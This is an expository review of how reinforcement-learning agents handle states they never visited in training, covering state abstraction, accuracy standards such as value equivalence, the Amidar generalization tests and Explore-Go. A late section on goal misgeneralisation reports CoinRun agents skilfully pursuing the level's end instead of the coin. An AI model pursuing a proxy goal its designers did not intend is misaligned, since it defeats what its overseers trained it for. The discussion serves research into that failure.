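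A standard argument in statistical learning gives a guarantee for unvisited states within a single task. Suppose a designer writes down 1,000 candidate abstractions, each with an action for every class. She then draws 500 states independently from some distribution, works out the best action in each, and finds a candidate that is right on all 500. A candidate that was wrong on more than 2% of states would pass this test with a probability below 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Across all 1,000 candidates, the chance that any such candidate passes is at most about 4%. She can be fairly confident that the one she found is right on at least 98% of states drawn from the same distribution, even though she may never have checked nearly all of them.

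The guarantee requires choosing the candidates before seeing the data, knowing the best action in every sampled state, and drawing the states independently. A reinforcement-learning agent typically meets neither of the last two conditions, because it doesn't know the best actions in advance and each state it visits depends on the one before. The states it meets later must also come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, and that distribution will change if the agent's policy does.

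Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers a proportion of states, not any particular one. This matters for unvisited states because an agent can miss a state in two ways. It may miss a backgammon position by chance, in which case we can still infer something about that position from the sample. But the agent in the corridor never turns right, so the green room has zero probability in its training distribution. An abstraction could be right on 100% of that distribution and still be wrong about the green room.

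### Fewer classes, wider reach

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert) studies this harder case, in which training and test states need not overlap at all. It treats the agent's entire history of actions and observations as its state. There are infinitely many possible histories, but the agent can experience only finitely many, so it can learn a good action for every history only if it sorts them into a finite number of classes.

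Their condition for merging is a relaxed form of bisimulation that allows mismatches in rewards and transitions, but weights each one by how often a given policy visits the state where it occurs. In a very long row of cells with a reward at the left end, every cell has a different value, so a condition based on equal action values merges nothing. Under the relaxed condition, the two classes "at the reward" and "not there yet" can be enough. The result depends heavily on the policy. Under a policy that always moves right, away from the reward, the whole row can merge into a single class, because mismatches in cells that the policy never visits have zero weight. For a test in new states, the relevant visits are those that the learned policy and the best policy would make during the test, not those made in training.

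Mustakim and Lehnert prove an upper limit on how much reward the agent can lose in the test, and identify four sources of error:

1. The classes are too coarse for any policy based on them to be optimal.
2. The agent trained for too few steps to learn enough about every class.
3. The test takes the agent into classes that it rarely or never met in training.
4. The classes behave differently in the test, so the policy that was best in training no longer is.

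The trap in the green room can cause either the first or the last of these. If the agent may enter both rooms during the test, the merged class is too coarse, because no single action is right in both. If someone closes off the blue room, leaving is right for the whole class, and the agent fails only because it learned about the class from the blue room.

Making the classes finer reduces the first error but makes the agent more likely to reach a class it has never visited. Mustakim and Lehnert estimate this risk by assuming that training and test visits are each spread over n classes at random, with every possible spread equally likely. After T steps of training, the expected share of test time in unvisited classes is then (n − 1)/(T + n − 1). With 1,000 training steps, this is under 1% for 10 classes and about 50% for 1,000 classes. The assumption is crude, since in most real tasks the training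 visits are some guide to the test visits. But whatever the exact figures, the total loss is high with very few classes, falls as the classes become finer, and rises again when they become too fine.

The main demonstration is a version of the children's game "hot and cold" on an infinite grid. The agent moves up, down, left or right. It never sees its position, only whether each move took it closer to the goal ("warm") or farther away ("cold"). The abstraction keeps only the last k steps. During training, the agent starts within three steps of the goal, while in the main test it starts 50 steps away.

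The agent made far more mistakes when it remembered one or two steps than when it remembered four, because two steps are too few to show reliably which way the goal lies. Performance got worse again beyond four steps. Each step combines one of four actions with one of two observations, so there are up to 4,096 possible four-step memories but up to 262,144 six-step ones. Starting far from the goal produces long memories that never occurred in training, and the agent then acts at random. When its memory did match one from training, it still made few mistakes. Mistakes rose as the agent started farther from the goal, but not in proportion to the distance.

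A second task shows the same thing with only three classes. The agent stands in a corridor and sees a sign telling it to go left or right, after which every location looks blank. An agent that remembers only the sign reaches the goal by the shortest route from any distance. An agent that uses its full history soon does no better than chance as the starting distance grows, because it has never experienced histories of five or ten steps. But the three classes don't help if training never includes a "left" sign, because the agent has a suitable class for that situation but hasn't learned what to do in it.

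These agents did not learn their abstractions or, in the usual sense, their policies. In the hot-and-cold game, the researchers chose the form of memory and computed the policy by listing every memory that could arise from the training starts, using the true positions to decide which actions were best. This isolates the effect of class size, but it doesn't show whether a learning agent would find suitable classes by itself, which Mustakim and Lehnert leave to future work. Having few classes is also not enough on its own. For example, three classes that sorted histories by the remainder when their length is divided by three would be useless in the corridor.

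### The class and its unvisited member

Coarse classes help an agent act well in new states, but they also limit what it can represent. If an agent merges the blue and green rooms completely, none of its internal states differs between them, so it can't represent the difference. It may have an internal state for "a room with a button", which applies to the green room, but that state isn't about the green room in particular, because the agent can't tell the two rooms apart. Similarly, a traveller who knows how airports work can find her gate in an airport she has never visited, without ever having thought about that airport before.

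Merging the rooms also doesn't help the agent while it is in the corridor. Its entry for turning right still has its initial value, because it has never turned right and the corridor isn't grouped with any other state. The agent can use the shared values only once it is inside the green room. If the agent had a model that predicted "turning right leads to a room with a button", the prediction would pick out the green room by how to get there, even though the agent couldn't represent the room's colour.

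A plain table separates the rooms completely, which has the opposite drawback. The table has an entry for the green room, but the agent has no information to put in it until it visits the room.

Function approximation allows something in between. Suppose the value of pressing is w₁ + w₂x, where x is 1 in a green room and 0 in a blue one. Training in the blue room brings w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at its initial 0, so this agent gives the green room a value of 1, as the merging agent does. After one press on the trap, with a learning rate of 0.5, both weights fall by 1. The green room's value is now −1, which is correct, but the blue room's has dropped to 0. A few more visits to each room will bring both values close to the truth. Equal outputs in two states therefore do not show that an agent has merged them. A better test is to train a copy of the agent in both states with different rewards and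 check whether its outputs separate. If they do, this shows only that the agent can learn the distinction, not that it was already using it.

So an agent may represent a class of states without representing the unvisited state in it. Representing the class might still be enough for the agent to have a belief about that state, depending on what beliefs require.

### Values in the way an agent divides the world

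The conditions for merging states all refer to rewards or to the actions that earn them, so how an agent groups states probably reveals something about what it was trained to do. Aronowitz asks whether the grouping merely reflects an agent's values or is part of them.

Aronowitz imagines three robots in the same hedge mazes. The one that trims the hedges needs to represent their height and length. The one that finds its way through needs only a floor plan. The one that clears obstacles needs to represent where they are and how heavy they are. Someone who saw only how each robot divided the maze into states could guess which robot did which job. But Aronowitz does not think these robots have values beyond their rewards. A designer could fix the rewards first, then choose the division that best balances the quality of the plans against the computation needed to make them. In that case, the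 division follows from the rewards and adds no further values.

She argues that it does not follow in people. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer believes that it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, yet when she plans lunch she still asks herself, "meat or dairy?" Another question, such as "spicy or not?", might have led to a different lunch. Her old values still affect what she does through the options she considers, and no one could predict this from her present explicit values. Aronowitz concludes that the old values are still among Masha's values, and that she is ambivalent.

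One could object that Masha has kept a habit rather than a value. Aronowitz answers with the example of Hamza, who cares about birds but chooses windows by whether they have one pane or two, although the coating affects birds far more. If he consistently overlooks distinctions that matter to birds, it seems fair to doubt how fully he cares about them. The example is persuasive about attention, but it doesn't settle whether Masha values something or has merely failed to update a habit. The evidence is also thinner here than elsewhere in the argument. Psychologists have found that French and German speakers divide films of moving people into events differently, which shows that such divisions have sources other than a person's current goals. Aronowitz knows of no study that tests whether the divisions preserve values a person has given up.

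She limits her conclusion to humans and other agents whose divisions have an independent and intelligible history. Trained networks may or may not qualify. Brown and Young trained maze agents on one object and then another, and the agents kept favouring features that only the earlier training had rewarded. In this they are closer to Masha than to the hedge robots. This is at most a hint that trained networks qualify, because a preference between objects is not a division into states. Whether or not they do, an agent's current reward may not explain which unvisited states it treats as familiar.

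### States that come from goals

In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) start with the goal and derive the states from it. The usual theory of abstraction instead starts with a set of true states and a reward function, then determines which states an agent may merge.

In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) define an experience as a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Two distributions are equivalent if the goal ranks them equally. Each set of equivalent distributions is one state, which they call "telic", from the Greek for "end" or "purpose". They illustrate this with six walking routes to a park. For someone who only wants to get to the park, all six belong to one state. If she also wants coffee, the same routes split into two states, one for those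 that pass her favourite café and one for those that don't. Similarly, an agent can treat the two rooms as one state if its goal is to press any button, but not if its goal is to end up in a green room.

The 2023 paper applies the theory to rats that smelled an odour and then chose between two wells of sugar water. In each block of trials, one well delivered its liquid sooner or in a larger amount. The researchers scored each rat's history by a weighted sum of three differences, between large and small amounts, short and long delays, and right and left choices. Histories of the same length with the same score count as the same state. The researchers found the weights that best fitted each rat's behaviour. The rats' weights for amount and delay, but not for side, were significantly larger than those of simulated rats that chose at random.

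The experiment shows how to estimate a goal from behaviour, but it is weak evidence that rats form states in this way. Almost any theory of reward would predict that rats prefer more sugar water sooner, and the researchers did not check whether the rats' brains represented histories with equal scores in the same way. The 2025 paper predicts that brain activity for experiences that serve the same goal converges at higher levels of processing, and checking this would be a more direct test.

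Amir and colleagues also acknowledge that they have moved part of the problem elsewhere. Their theory needs given sets of observations and actions instead of a given set of states, but those observations and actions already divide up the world.

On this account, a route the walker has never taken already belongs to a state, because her goal ranks every route, including this one. But she may not know which state it belongs to. Given her goal, that depends on whether the route passes the café. To find out, she needs a map or some other way of predicting where the route goes.

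## Choose a standard of accuracy

Researchers use at least four tests of accuracy for an agent's answer about an unvisited state, and an agent can pass one and fail another. Similarly, a walker can find a café with a map that puts it on the right street, but if the map's distances are all wrong, she can't use it to work out whether she can get there in ten minutes.

### Values and rankings

The simplest test compares the agent's value for a state with the true value:

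error(s) = v̂(s) − v_π(s)

Here v_π(s) is the true value of s under the policy π. For the straight line in cell 2 of the six-cell row, the error is 0.634 − 0.656 = −0.022. The error depends on the policy. The blue room is worth 1 under a policy that presses the button and 0 under one that always walks out, so an estimate of 1 has no error under the first policy and an error of 1 under the second.

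A different test is whether the action the agent rates highest in s is also the one with the highest optimal value Q\*(s, a). In the blue room, where pressing is worth 1 and leaving 0.81, an agent that rates them at 0.90 and 0.91 is off by only 0.10 on each, but it fails because it leaves. Leaving lowers its return by 0.19 if it presses on its next visit, and it loses the whole reward if it makes the same mistake every time. An agent that rates them at 10 and 8.1 passes because it presses, even though its values are ten times too high.

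If every error is smaller than half the gap between the best action and the next best, the ranking must be right. In the blue room, half the gap is 0.095, so errors of 0.10 are just large enough to reverse the ranking. But a correct ranking alone is weak evidence about an unvisited state, because with two actions, an agent that chooses at random is right half the time.

### Next states and what they are worth

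For an agent with a model, one can also ask whether the model predicts the right next states. Its probabilities P̂(s′ | s, a) should match the true P(s′ | s, a). The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) log( P(s′ | s, a) / P̂(s′ | s, a) ), summing over the next states s′

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and infinite when the model rules out something that can happen. Researchers usually fit a model by maximum likelihood, choosing the model that makes the recorded transitions most probable. With enough data, this amounts to minimizing the average divergence.

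Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) propose a looser standard in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Planning methods use a model to compute updates of the form

(T_π v)(s) = E( r + γv(s′) )

where π picks the action and v is any function that assigns a number to each state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets, in every state. A model counts as right if it is value equivalent to the true environment, whatever else it gets wrong.

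Suppose a door in the corridor leads to a red room worth 1 or a yellow room worth 0.5, with equal probability. There is also a grey room worth 0.75, but the door never leads there. A model that always predicts the grey room is always wrong about the next state, and its divergence from the true distribution is infinite. Yet it gives exactly the right value for the door, because the average value of the next room is 0.75 under both the model and the true probabilities. With a discount of 0.9, the door's value is 0.675 in both cases.

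Now suppose the rewards change so that the yellow room is worth 1 and the other two are worth nothing. The door's true value is 0.45, but the model gives it 0. Under the old rewards, any model that gave red and yellow equal probabilities was good enough. The new rewards also require the probability of yellow to be one half, and only the true model meets both conditions.

Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that adding policies or functions can shrink the set of value-equivalent models but not enlarge it. Once the policies cover every action and there are as many independent functions as states, the set contains only the true model, or is empty if the true model was not among the candidates.

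"The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" argues for the looser standard because an agent has limited capacity and should not use it on details that make no difference to its plans. Maximum likelihood can pick the wrong model even when one of the candidates is perfectly value equivalent. The paper compares the two standards using data from random behaviour in several small tasks, including a grid with four rooms and a pole balanced on a cart. One model was fitted by maximum likelihood and another by value equivalence, and the policy computed from each was run in the real task. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity.

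More recent work on larger problems reports a wider gap between predicting states accurately and reaching goals. *VPFlow* (2026) trains agents to reach goals using only fixed data. Its planner works with latents, the network's internal codes for states. One version of the model was trained to predict the next latent, and the other to predict values. Training on latents reduced the error in predicting them by a factor of between ten and a hundred million, but the success rate did not improve on any of four datasets. It fell from 78.4% to 28.0% on one and from 79.2% to zero on another.

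These figures are weaker evidence against predicting states than they appear. The paper attributes the failure to collapse, in which the codes lose the differences between states. In the extreme case, a network that gives every state the same code can predict the next code perfectly without containing any information about the next state. The network's prediction error was tiny when measured on its own codes, but this is little evidence of whether the model would have predicted the actual surroundings. An evaluator should therefore check what a model's prediction error is measured on before drawing conclusions from it.

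*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) also reports better planning from values than from prediction alone. Its method trains the internal codes so that the distance between two of them approximates how hard it is to get from one state to the other. But according to the paper, prediction is probably more robust when outcomes are random and may produce more general representations. If so, the better standard depends on whether the agent will keep doing the task it trained on.

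### What training checks

When an agent learns values, the usual objective is the squared error in value, weighted by how often the agent visits each state:

E(w) = Σ μ(s) ( v_π(s) − v̂(s, w) )², summing over all states s

The share μ(s) is the proportion of training visits that go to s. In the six-cell example, cells 3 to 6 each have a share of one quarter, and the line's weighted squared error is about 0.00002. Cells 1 and 2 have a share of zero, so an error there adds nothing to the total, whether it is 0.02 or 2,000.

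Training therefore constrains the answer in an unvisited state only through the weights that state shares with visited ones. An evaluator can count the states in different proportions than training did. If all six cells count equally, the line's squared error is about 20 times larger, although the agent hasn't changed.

Temporal-difference methods minimize a slightly different error, the projected Bellman error. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) explains that this error is computed by projecting the mismatch between each estimate and its bootstrapped target onto the functions the approximator can represent. It therefore counts only the part of the mismatch that the agent's features could correct, which is why the bootstrapped line settled at 0.641 for cell 2 instead of 0.634. The objective still gives no weight to states outside the data.

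The same gap exists when an agent learns a model. Maximum likelihood averages over recorded transitions. The definition of value equivalence covers every state, but the loss that Grimm and colleagues minimize in practice covers only the states they sampled.

### A trap in cell 2

If we put a trap in cell 2 that ends the episode with no reward, the cell's true value drops to 0. The training data and the agents' answers stay the same.

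| | Value for cell 2 | Error without the trap | Error with the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0 | −0.656 | 0 |
| Cells 1 to 3 grouped | 0.729 | 0.073 | 0.729 |
| Straight line in the cell number | 0.634 | −0.022 | 0.634 |
| The feature 0.9^(6−s) | 0.656 | 0 | 0.656 |

The agent that was exactly right is now off by 0.656. The tabular agent, whose value of 0 was never updated, was the furthest off and is now exactly right.

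Accuracy therefore depends on how well the agent's answer matches the world. Inspecting the agent and its training data can't show whether 0.634 is nearly right or completely wrong, because the agent and the data are the same with or without the trap. To find out, someone has to look at cell 2 or have good reason to assume that it resembles the other cells.

The evidence is also the same in both worlds, so if 0.634 was a reasonable estimate without the trap, it is just as reasonable with it. A reasonable estimate can even be wrong in every possible case. Suppose a designer knows that one row in ten has a trap in cell 2 but can't tell which. The value for cell 2 that minimizes her average squared error is 0.9 × 0.656, or 0.590, which is wrong for every row, with or without a trap.

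The evaluator's standard of accuracy also determines whether the trap counts as a failure. The agent can only move right, so its ranking of actions in cell 2 is trivially correct. The error in value matters only if something depends on that value, such as another agent's choice between starting in cell 2 and starting elsewhere.

A few visits to cell 2 would correct the table's value for it, but not necessarily the line's. If 1% of training visits went to cell 2 and the rest were spread evenly over cells 3 to 6, the best-fitting line would still give cell 2 a value of 0.598. With a fifth of all visits, it would give 0.254. A straight line can't match both the trap and the rising values to its right, so its fit depends on each cell's share of visits. Visiting a state therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate value for it, especially if the state is rare and differs sharply from its neighbours.

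### Low error and little use

Anyone can work out the true values in the six-cell row. In most problems researchers can't, so they estimate an agent's error from its own experience. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) argue in *What's a Good Prediction?* that such estimates can favour useless predictions over useful ones. They study predictions of the discounted future total of any signal the agent receives, not only reward.

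The thought experiment uses a signal that jumps from 0 to 1, stays there for a while, and drops back. The discount is 0.3, so a good prediction depends mostly on the next few steps and should rise shortly before the signal does. One estimator does this, though its values are somewhat off. The other, the "tracking" estimator, repeats the last value of the signal, so it is always late, but its total error is lower than the first estimator's.

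Suppose the signal stays at 1 for 20 steps, and totals are scaled so that a signal that is always 1 has a total of 1. The tracking estimator is off by a full 1 only twice, just before the signal rises and just before it falls. Its squared errors add up to about 2.2, compared with about 3.1 for an estimator with perfect timing whose values are always 40% too low. But if the signal is a collision, the tracking estimator's output rises only after the collision has happened, too late to serve as a warning.

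Kearney and colleagues then built a similar case in the video game Minecraft. The agent moved around a pen of 30 by 30 blocks. It saw 100 randomly chosen pixels from a 320 by 480 image and could feel whether it was touching something. The basic task was to predict whether the agent would feel a wall if it reached out. One predictor used features computed from the input. The other had a single constant feature, so nothing the agent saw could affect the prediction. The prediction could only drift up while the agent was touching a wall and down afterwards.

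The researchers ran 30 trials of 250,000 steps and scored both predictors with a running estimate of the projected Bellman error. The constant-feature predictor had the lower estimated error, probably because this measure counts only errors that a predictor's own features could correct, and a single constant can correct almost nothing. An agent can therefore score well because its features are too crude to reduce its remaining errors.

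The difference between the two touch predictions showed when other predictions depended on them. Kearney and colleagues trained predictors of what the touch prediction would be if the agent turned left or right, and gave all of them adequate features. In 150 examples of the agent approaching a wall and turning left, the predictors built on the constant-feature touch prediction failed badly. They indicated a wall on the right before the agent had turned, and a wall on the left while the agent was turning away from the wall. The predictors built on the other touch prediction came much closer to the truth, even though the two groups had nearly the same error scores.

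Kearney and colleagues suggest examining the learning process instead. Their algorithm adjusts a separate learning rate for each feature. A feature with a large weight and a small, stable learning rate is probably relevant to the prediction. They combined weight and learning rate into one measure, which distinguished the useful touch predictor from the useless one. This is promising, but they tested it in one simple room, against an alternative chosen because it was certain to fail.

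The useful predictions were also the more accurate ones when compared with what the agent really would have felt, so the study does not show that accuracy is irrelevant to usefulness. The researchers could tell that the tracking predictions were bad only because the room was simple enough to work out what the agent would have felt. The problem was with error scores that depended on the agent's features or on what it happened to experience. The researchers note that such scores count some states and not others, and unvisited states are never counted.

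### Adequate for what?

Some philosophers of science would say it is a mistake to look for a single standard. Parker writes in *Model Evaluation* that scientists should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. For example, *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how scientists gave some climate models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating certain other variables.

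Pesonen's *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling* extends this view to minds, drawing on reinforcement learning. Scientific models leave out most of what they describe and often add things that aren't there, yet people learn a great deal from them. More accuracy can even make a model harder to use. Pesonen concludes that representation involves a user and a purpose as well as a model and its target. A saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug can stand for three Lithuanian cities if someone wants to show where the cities lie. It makes no sense to ask whether the pepper mill really represents Kaunas apart from that use. Pesonen's broader claim is about what makes something a representation, which is a separate question from whether it is accurate.

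Engineers often take a similar view without the philosophical argument. *World Models* (2026), a survey, says that a world model only needs to capture what matters for prediction and control, not simulate the world perfectly. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, is an extreme case. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, its training scores predictions of reward, value and policy but never compares predicted states with real ones.

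One reply is that accuracy explains usefulness. If a map keeps getting people to the café, the best explanation is that something about the map matches the streets. Pesonen largely concedes this, writing that it would be "surprising (if not impossible)" for a model to support correct, non-trivial inferences without capturing important aspects of its target. But Pesonen treats accuracy as a practical requirement for a useful representation, not as part of what makes it a representation.

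The results on value equivalence show that a model can serve a single purpose while being right about very little. The model that predicted a grey room behind the door was right about one number, the average value, and wrong about everything else. The more purposes a model has to serve, the more it must get right, and only the true model serves them all. This favours the reply, because an agent that copes with many new goals probably has a model that is right about much more than value. But the pragmatist can use the same theorem in response. If an agent is too limited to hold the true model, no model it can hold will suit every purpose, so someone has to decide which purposes matter.

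In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), Jinke He and colleagues tested MuZero's model on policies it had not been trained on and found that it evaluated them poorly. This limits how much MuZero can improve its play by planning. The errors do less harm in practice because MuZero's search favours moves that its learned policy already recommends, and the model is more accurate for those moves. The model is therefore adequate for an agent that mostly does what it did before, but evaluating unfamiliar lines of play would require a more accurate one.

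Unvisited states are a problem for the pragmatist view. On Pesonen's account, an agent misrepresents its situation when it selects or builds the wrong model, and it detects this when its observations contradict its predictions. An agent that never enters cell 2 will never observe such a contradiction there. The value it gives that cell, 0.634, serves all its purposes, so it is hard to see what would make the value a mistake. Yet cell 2 contains a trap, and anyone who puts the agent there because of that value will lose the reward.

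A pragmatist could answer that the purposes of that person count as well. This is plausible, but then nobody can judge the agent's adequacy without knowing who will use it and how. Wallis (2026) raises a similar difficulty in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*. Adequacy for a purpose can be a poor tool for evaluating scientific data when the people who produce the data are not the people who use them. Her example comes from microbiome research, but trained agents also pass from builders to users. A builder who only ever starts the agent in cells 3 to 6 can truthfully call it adequate for her purposes, but a user who plans to start it in cell 2 will learn nothing about the trap from her assessment.

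## Test the agent in states kept out of its training

The user who plans to start the agent in cell 2 can test it there instead of relying on the builder's assessment. She switches learning off, places the agent in a state it has never visited, and records what it does and how much reward it collects. This procedure is simple, but it is harder to make sure that the state really is unvisited and to work out why the agent did well or badly.

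### Which states count as new

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) sorts an environment's states by how a trained agent could reach them. On-policy states are those the agent encounters when it follows its own policy from the training start. Off-policy states can be reached from the same start, but only if the agent acts differently. Unreachable states are possible under the environment's rules, but no sequence of actions leads to them from the training start. A screen of random pixels is not a state in this scheme, because no rule of the game determines what would follow it.

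Off-policy states need care, because the agent may have visited them. Most agents act partly at random early in training and wander through many states that their final policy avoids. An evaluator therefore has three cases to keep apart:

| | Example | Did the agent visit it in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Off the agent's usual path | A backgammon position that only a beginner's moves produce | Possibly, early on |
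| Reachable but never reached | The green room off the corridor | No, but only the training record can confirm it |
| Unreachable in training | Cells 1 and 2 of the row, for an agent that starts further right and only moves right | No, and the rules and starting points are enough to prove it |

Witty and colleagues favour testing in unreachable states partly because evaluators often have the training environment but no record of which states the agent visited. Another reason is that an agent with a lookup table could, with enough exploration, visit every reachable state and then act perfectly in all of them without generalising.

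Researchers define "reachable" in slightly different ways. Witty and colleagues call a state reachable if some policy reaches it with more than a small fixed probability. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) requires only a probability above zero. The two definitions are equivalent in a game without randomness. In backgammon, though, a given position twenty moves in depends on so many dice rolls that its probability is tiny under every policy. The first definition could class that position as unreachable even if TD-Gammon had once seen it, so the second is safer for games with dice.

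### What a language model may have read

These categories don't work well for language models. Brown and Young list four kinds of training that frontier AI systems typically go through, and only the last two are reinforcement learning. Before those, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

Suppose developers train a model by reinforcement to repair software and never let it play backgammon. Every backgammon position is then unvisited, in the sense that the model has never made a move or received a reward there. But its training text probably includes many annotated games, and one of them may contain the position an evaluator picks. If the model makes a strong move there, it may be repeating someone else's analysis. The evaluator would need records of both the states the model acted in and the states its training text described, and outsiders usually have neither.

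A model's output sometimes shows what it was trained on. In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, the puzzles are grids of numbers that each stand for a colour. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a short summary of the foundation's findings, reports that models used the correct colours without being told about them. These models had already seen the format, though the individual puzzles may still have been new to them.

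The best available remedy is to invent new states and keep them secret. ARC Prize (2026) does this for its latest test by keeping a set of games hidden. Developers can still see the general style of the hidden games from the public examples.

### A maze game with small changes

Witty and colleagues created their unreachable states in Amidar, an Atari game that resembles Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid, scores the first time it crosses each line segment, and dies if it touches any of five enemies. The researchers wrote their own version of the game so that they could change the game's state as well as the picture on the screen. The agent saw only the pixels of the current frame and the three before it. It was a deep Q-network with the best refinements of the time, and its training reward levelled off after about 50 million actions.

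They produced off-policy states in three ways. In one, the agent took over from a human player partway through a game. In another, it took over from a differently trained agent. In the third, it played normally for 100 to 900 steps, made 10 or 20 random moves, and then resumed.

To create the unreachable states, the researchers made one of five changes to the game before play began. A poor score could simply mean that the altered game was harder, so they also trained a separate agent on each altered version to see what score was possible.

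| Change before play | Reward of an agent trained with the change, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| One line segment added | 94% |
| Player starts in a random place | 90% |
| One to four line segments already filled in | 77% |
| One enemy moved 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

The ordinary agent did worst when some segments were already filled in or when it started in a random place. It mostly stood still, and often died without crossing any segment. In one example, filling in one segment cut its reward to about a tenth, although this put it slightly closer to finishing the level. Agents trained with these two changes earned 77% and 90% of the baseline, so the states were not too hard. The version with fewer enemies doesn't support the same conclusion, because even an agent trained on it earned only 14% of the baseline. This is odd, since removing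 enemies ought to make the game easier.

The agent also overestimated the value of every kind of off-policy and unreachable state. In the normal game, its errors were small and fell about equally on either side of zero. The overestimates were largest where the reward was lowest, and Witty and colleagues conclude that choosing well and estimating values well are related. Part of this pattern follows from how they measured error. They compared each estimate with the reward the agent then collected, so if the estimate stays the same and the agent collects less, the overestimate grows by the difference.

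They then tried to train agents that would perform better in changed games. Training until the reward stopped improving made the agent slightly worse in these games than stopping earlier, and shrinking some of the network's layers helped a little. Starting every training game with 50 random actions helped by far the most. That agent earned almost twice as much reward in all five kinds of unreachable state, and when an enemy had been moved, its performance came close to that of the agent trained for that change.

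The study covers one game and one family of algorithms, both now old. The game is unusually easy to memorise, because it always starts in the same position and the enemies follow a fixed timetable. An agent can do well by learning a single sequence of moves, and a network that had done so might well stand still when the opening picture changed. Random opening moves helped, which fits this explanation, because they make a single memorised sequence useless.

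### Why exploring reachable states helps elsewhere

Random opening moves improved the agent's play even in states that no exploration could have reached. Weltevrede and colleagues suggest why, using the example of a cross-shaped grid with the goal at its centre. In each of four training tasks, the agent starts in a different arm against a different background colour. The top arm, for example, might always be blue. The agent can step directly from the end of one arm to the end of the next.

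An agent that has learned the shortest routes sees little besides those routes, where colour perfectly predicts the right move. For example, it can learn to go down whenever the background is blue. This rule earns full reward in training but doesn't specify a move when the background is orange. An agent that explores also sees the blue background in the other three arms, where going down is wrong. Once every colour has appeared equally often in every arm, a rule based on colour alone is right only a quarter of the time, while a rule based on position is always right. The position rule also works when the background is orange, even though the agent has never seen orange and could not have changed the background through its actions.

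In Explore-Go, the agent starts each training episode by ignoring rewards and looking for new states for a random number of steps. Ordinary training then begins from the state it has reached. Only these later steps train the policy, so the agent can pass through a state without learning anything from it. An evaluator who wants to know what shaped the policy should therefore count the states in the policy's training data, not every state the agent has visited.

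Weltevrede and colleagues compared PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, with and without the exploration phase in 100 runs on the cross. The agent coped with new background colours only with the exploration phase. They also report better performance with Explore-Go on the ProcGen games.

They acknowledge that this is no guarantee, because an agent can act perfectly in every reachable state and arbitrarily badly in an unreachable one. Exploration teaches the agent to ignore whatever made no difference during training. An agent trained this way would press the button in the green room with the trap if colour had made no difference until then.

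### Skilled play towards the wrong goal

The Amidar agent failed by standing still, but an agent can also fail while acting skilfully in a new state. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues published the classic example in 2022, using CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, agents often ran past it to the end, avoiding the obstacles as competently as before.

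The training rewards couldn't distinguish "get the coin" from "get to the end" because the two goals coincided in every training level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, it can produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens or which goal the agent will pursue.

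Brown and Young tried to predict an agent's goal from its training history. They measured the shape and colour preferences of 108 agents that had trained in mazes of 8 by 8 cells, with a new maze in every episode. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the right object and lost 0.1 for every other step, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. Each training maze contained one object, so the agents could not have encountered the test mazes, which contained two, during training. In 210 of the 276 test pairings, at least one object was of a kind that none of these agents had trained on. Each agent played 100 episodes per pairing, and they recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

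Under this scoring, the difference between two objects' scores determines the probability that the agent picks the higher-scoring one. A one-point lead means 73%, and a two-point lead means 88%. This is demanding, because if A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, the agent must choose A over C 88% of the time. An agent that wandered at random, or whose preferences went in circles, would not fit. The scores predicted unseen pairings well, which is good evidence that the agents' choices in these new mazes were systematic. Crosses attracted them most and black objects least. Agents trained on a greater variety of features also pursued a greater variety of new objects.

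Brown and Young predict these preferences from training history with a method they call latent policy gradients. It simulates the agent using a few numbers that determine how likely the simulated agent is to choose each object, with no maze, images or large network. The simulation goes through the real agent's training history, adjusting the numbers step by step so that the simulated agent chooses the rewarded object more often. The final numbers give a predicted choice for every test pairing, which Brown and Young compare with the real agent's choice. To test the method more widely, they trained another 190 agents, this time with a distracting object in the maze that had no effect on the reward. They report strong predictive accuracy, including for types of training history that they had not used to fit the method.

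So an evaluator who knows an agent's training history might be able to predict its choices in new states without testing each one. This worked in toy mazes where objects vary in two obvious ways. In a realistic environment, someone would first have to work out which features the agent might be following. CoinRun's designers, for example, could easily have overlooked "the right-hand end" of the level as a possible feature.

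When neither object in a maze is one the agent trained on, neither choice counts as a failure. The CoinRun agents did fail to do what their designers wanted, but running past the coin doesn't show that they failed to represent where it was. They may have represented its position without using it to choose their actions.

### Games without instructions

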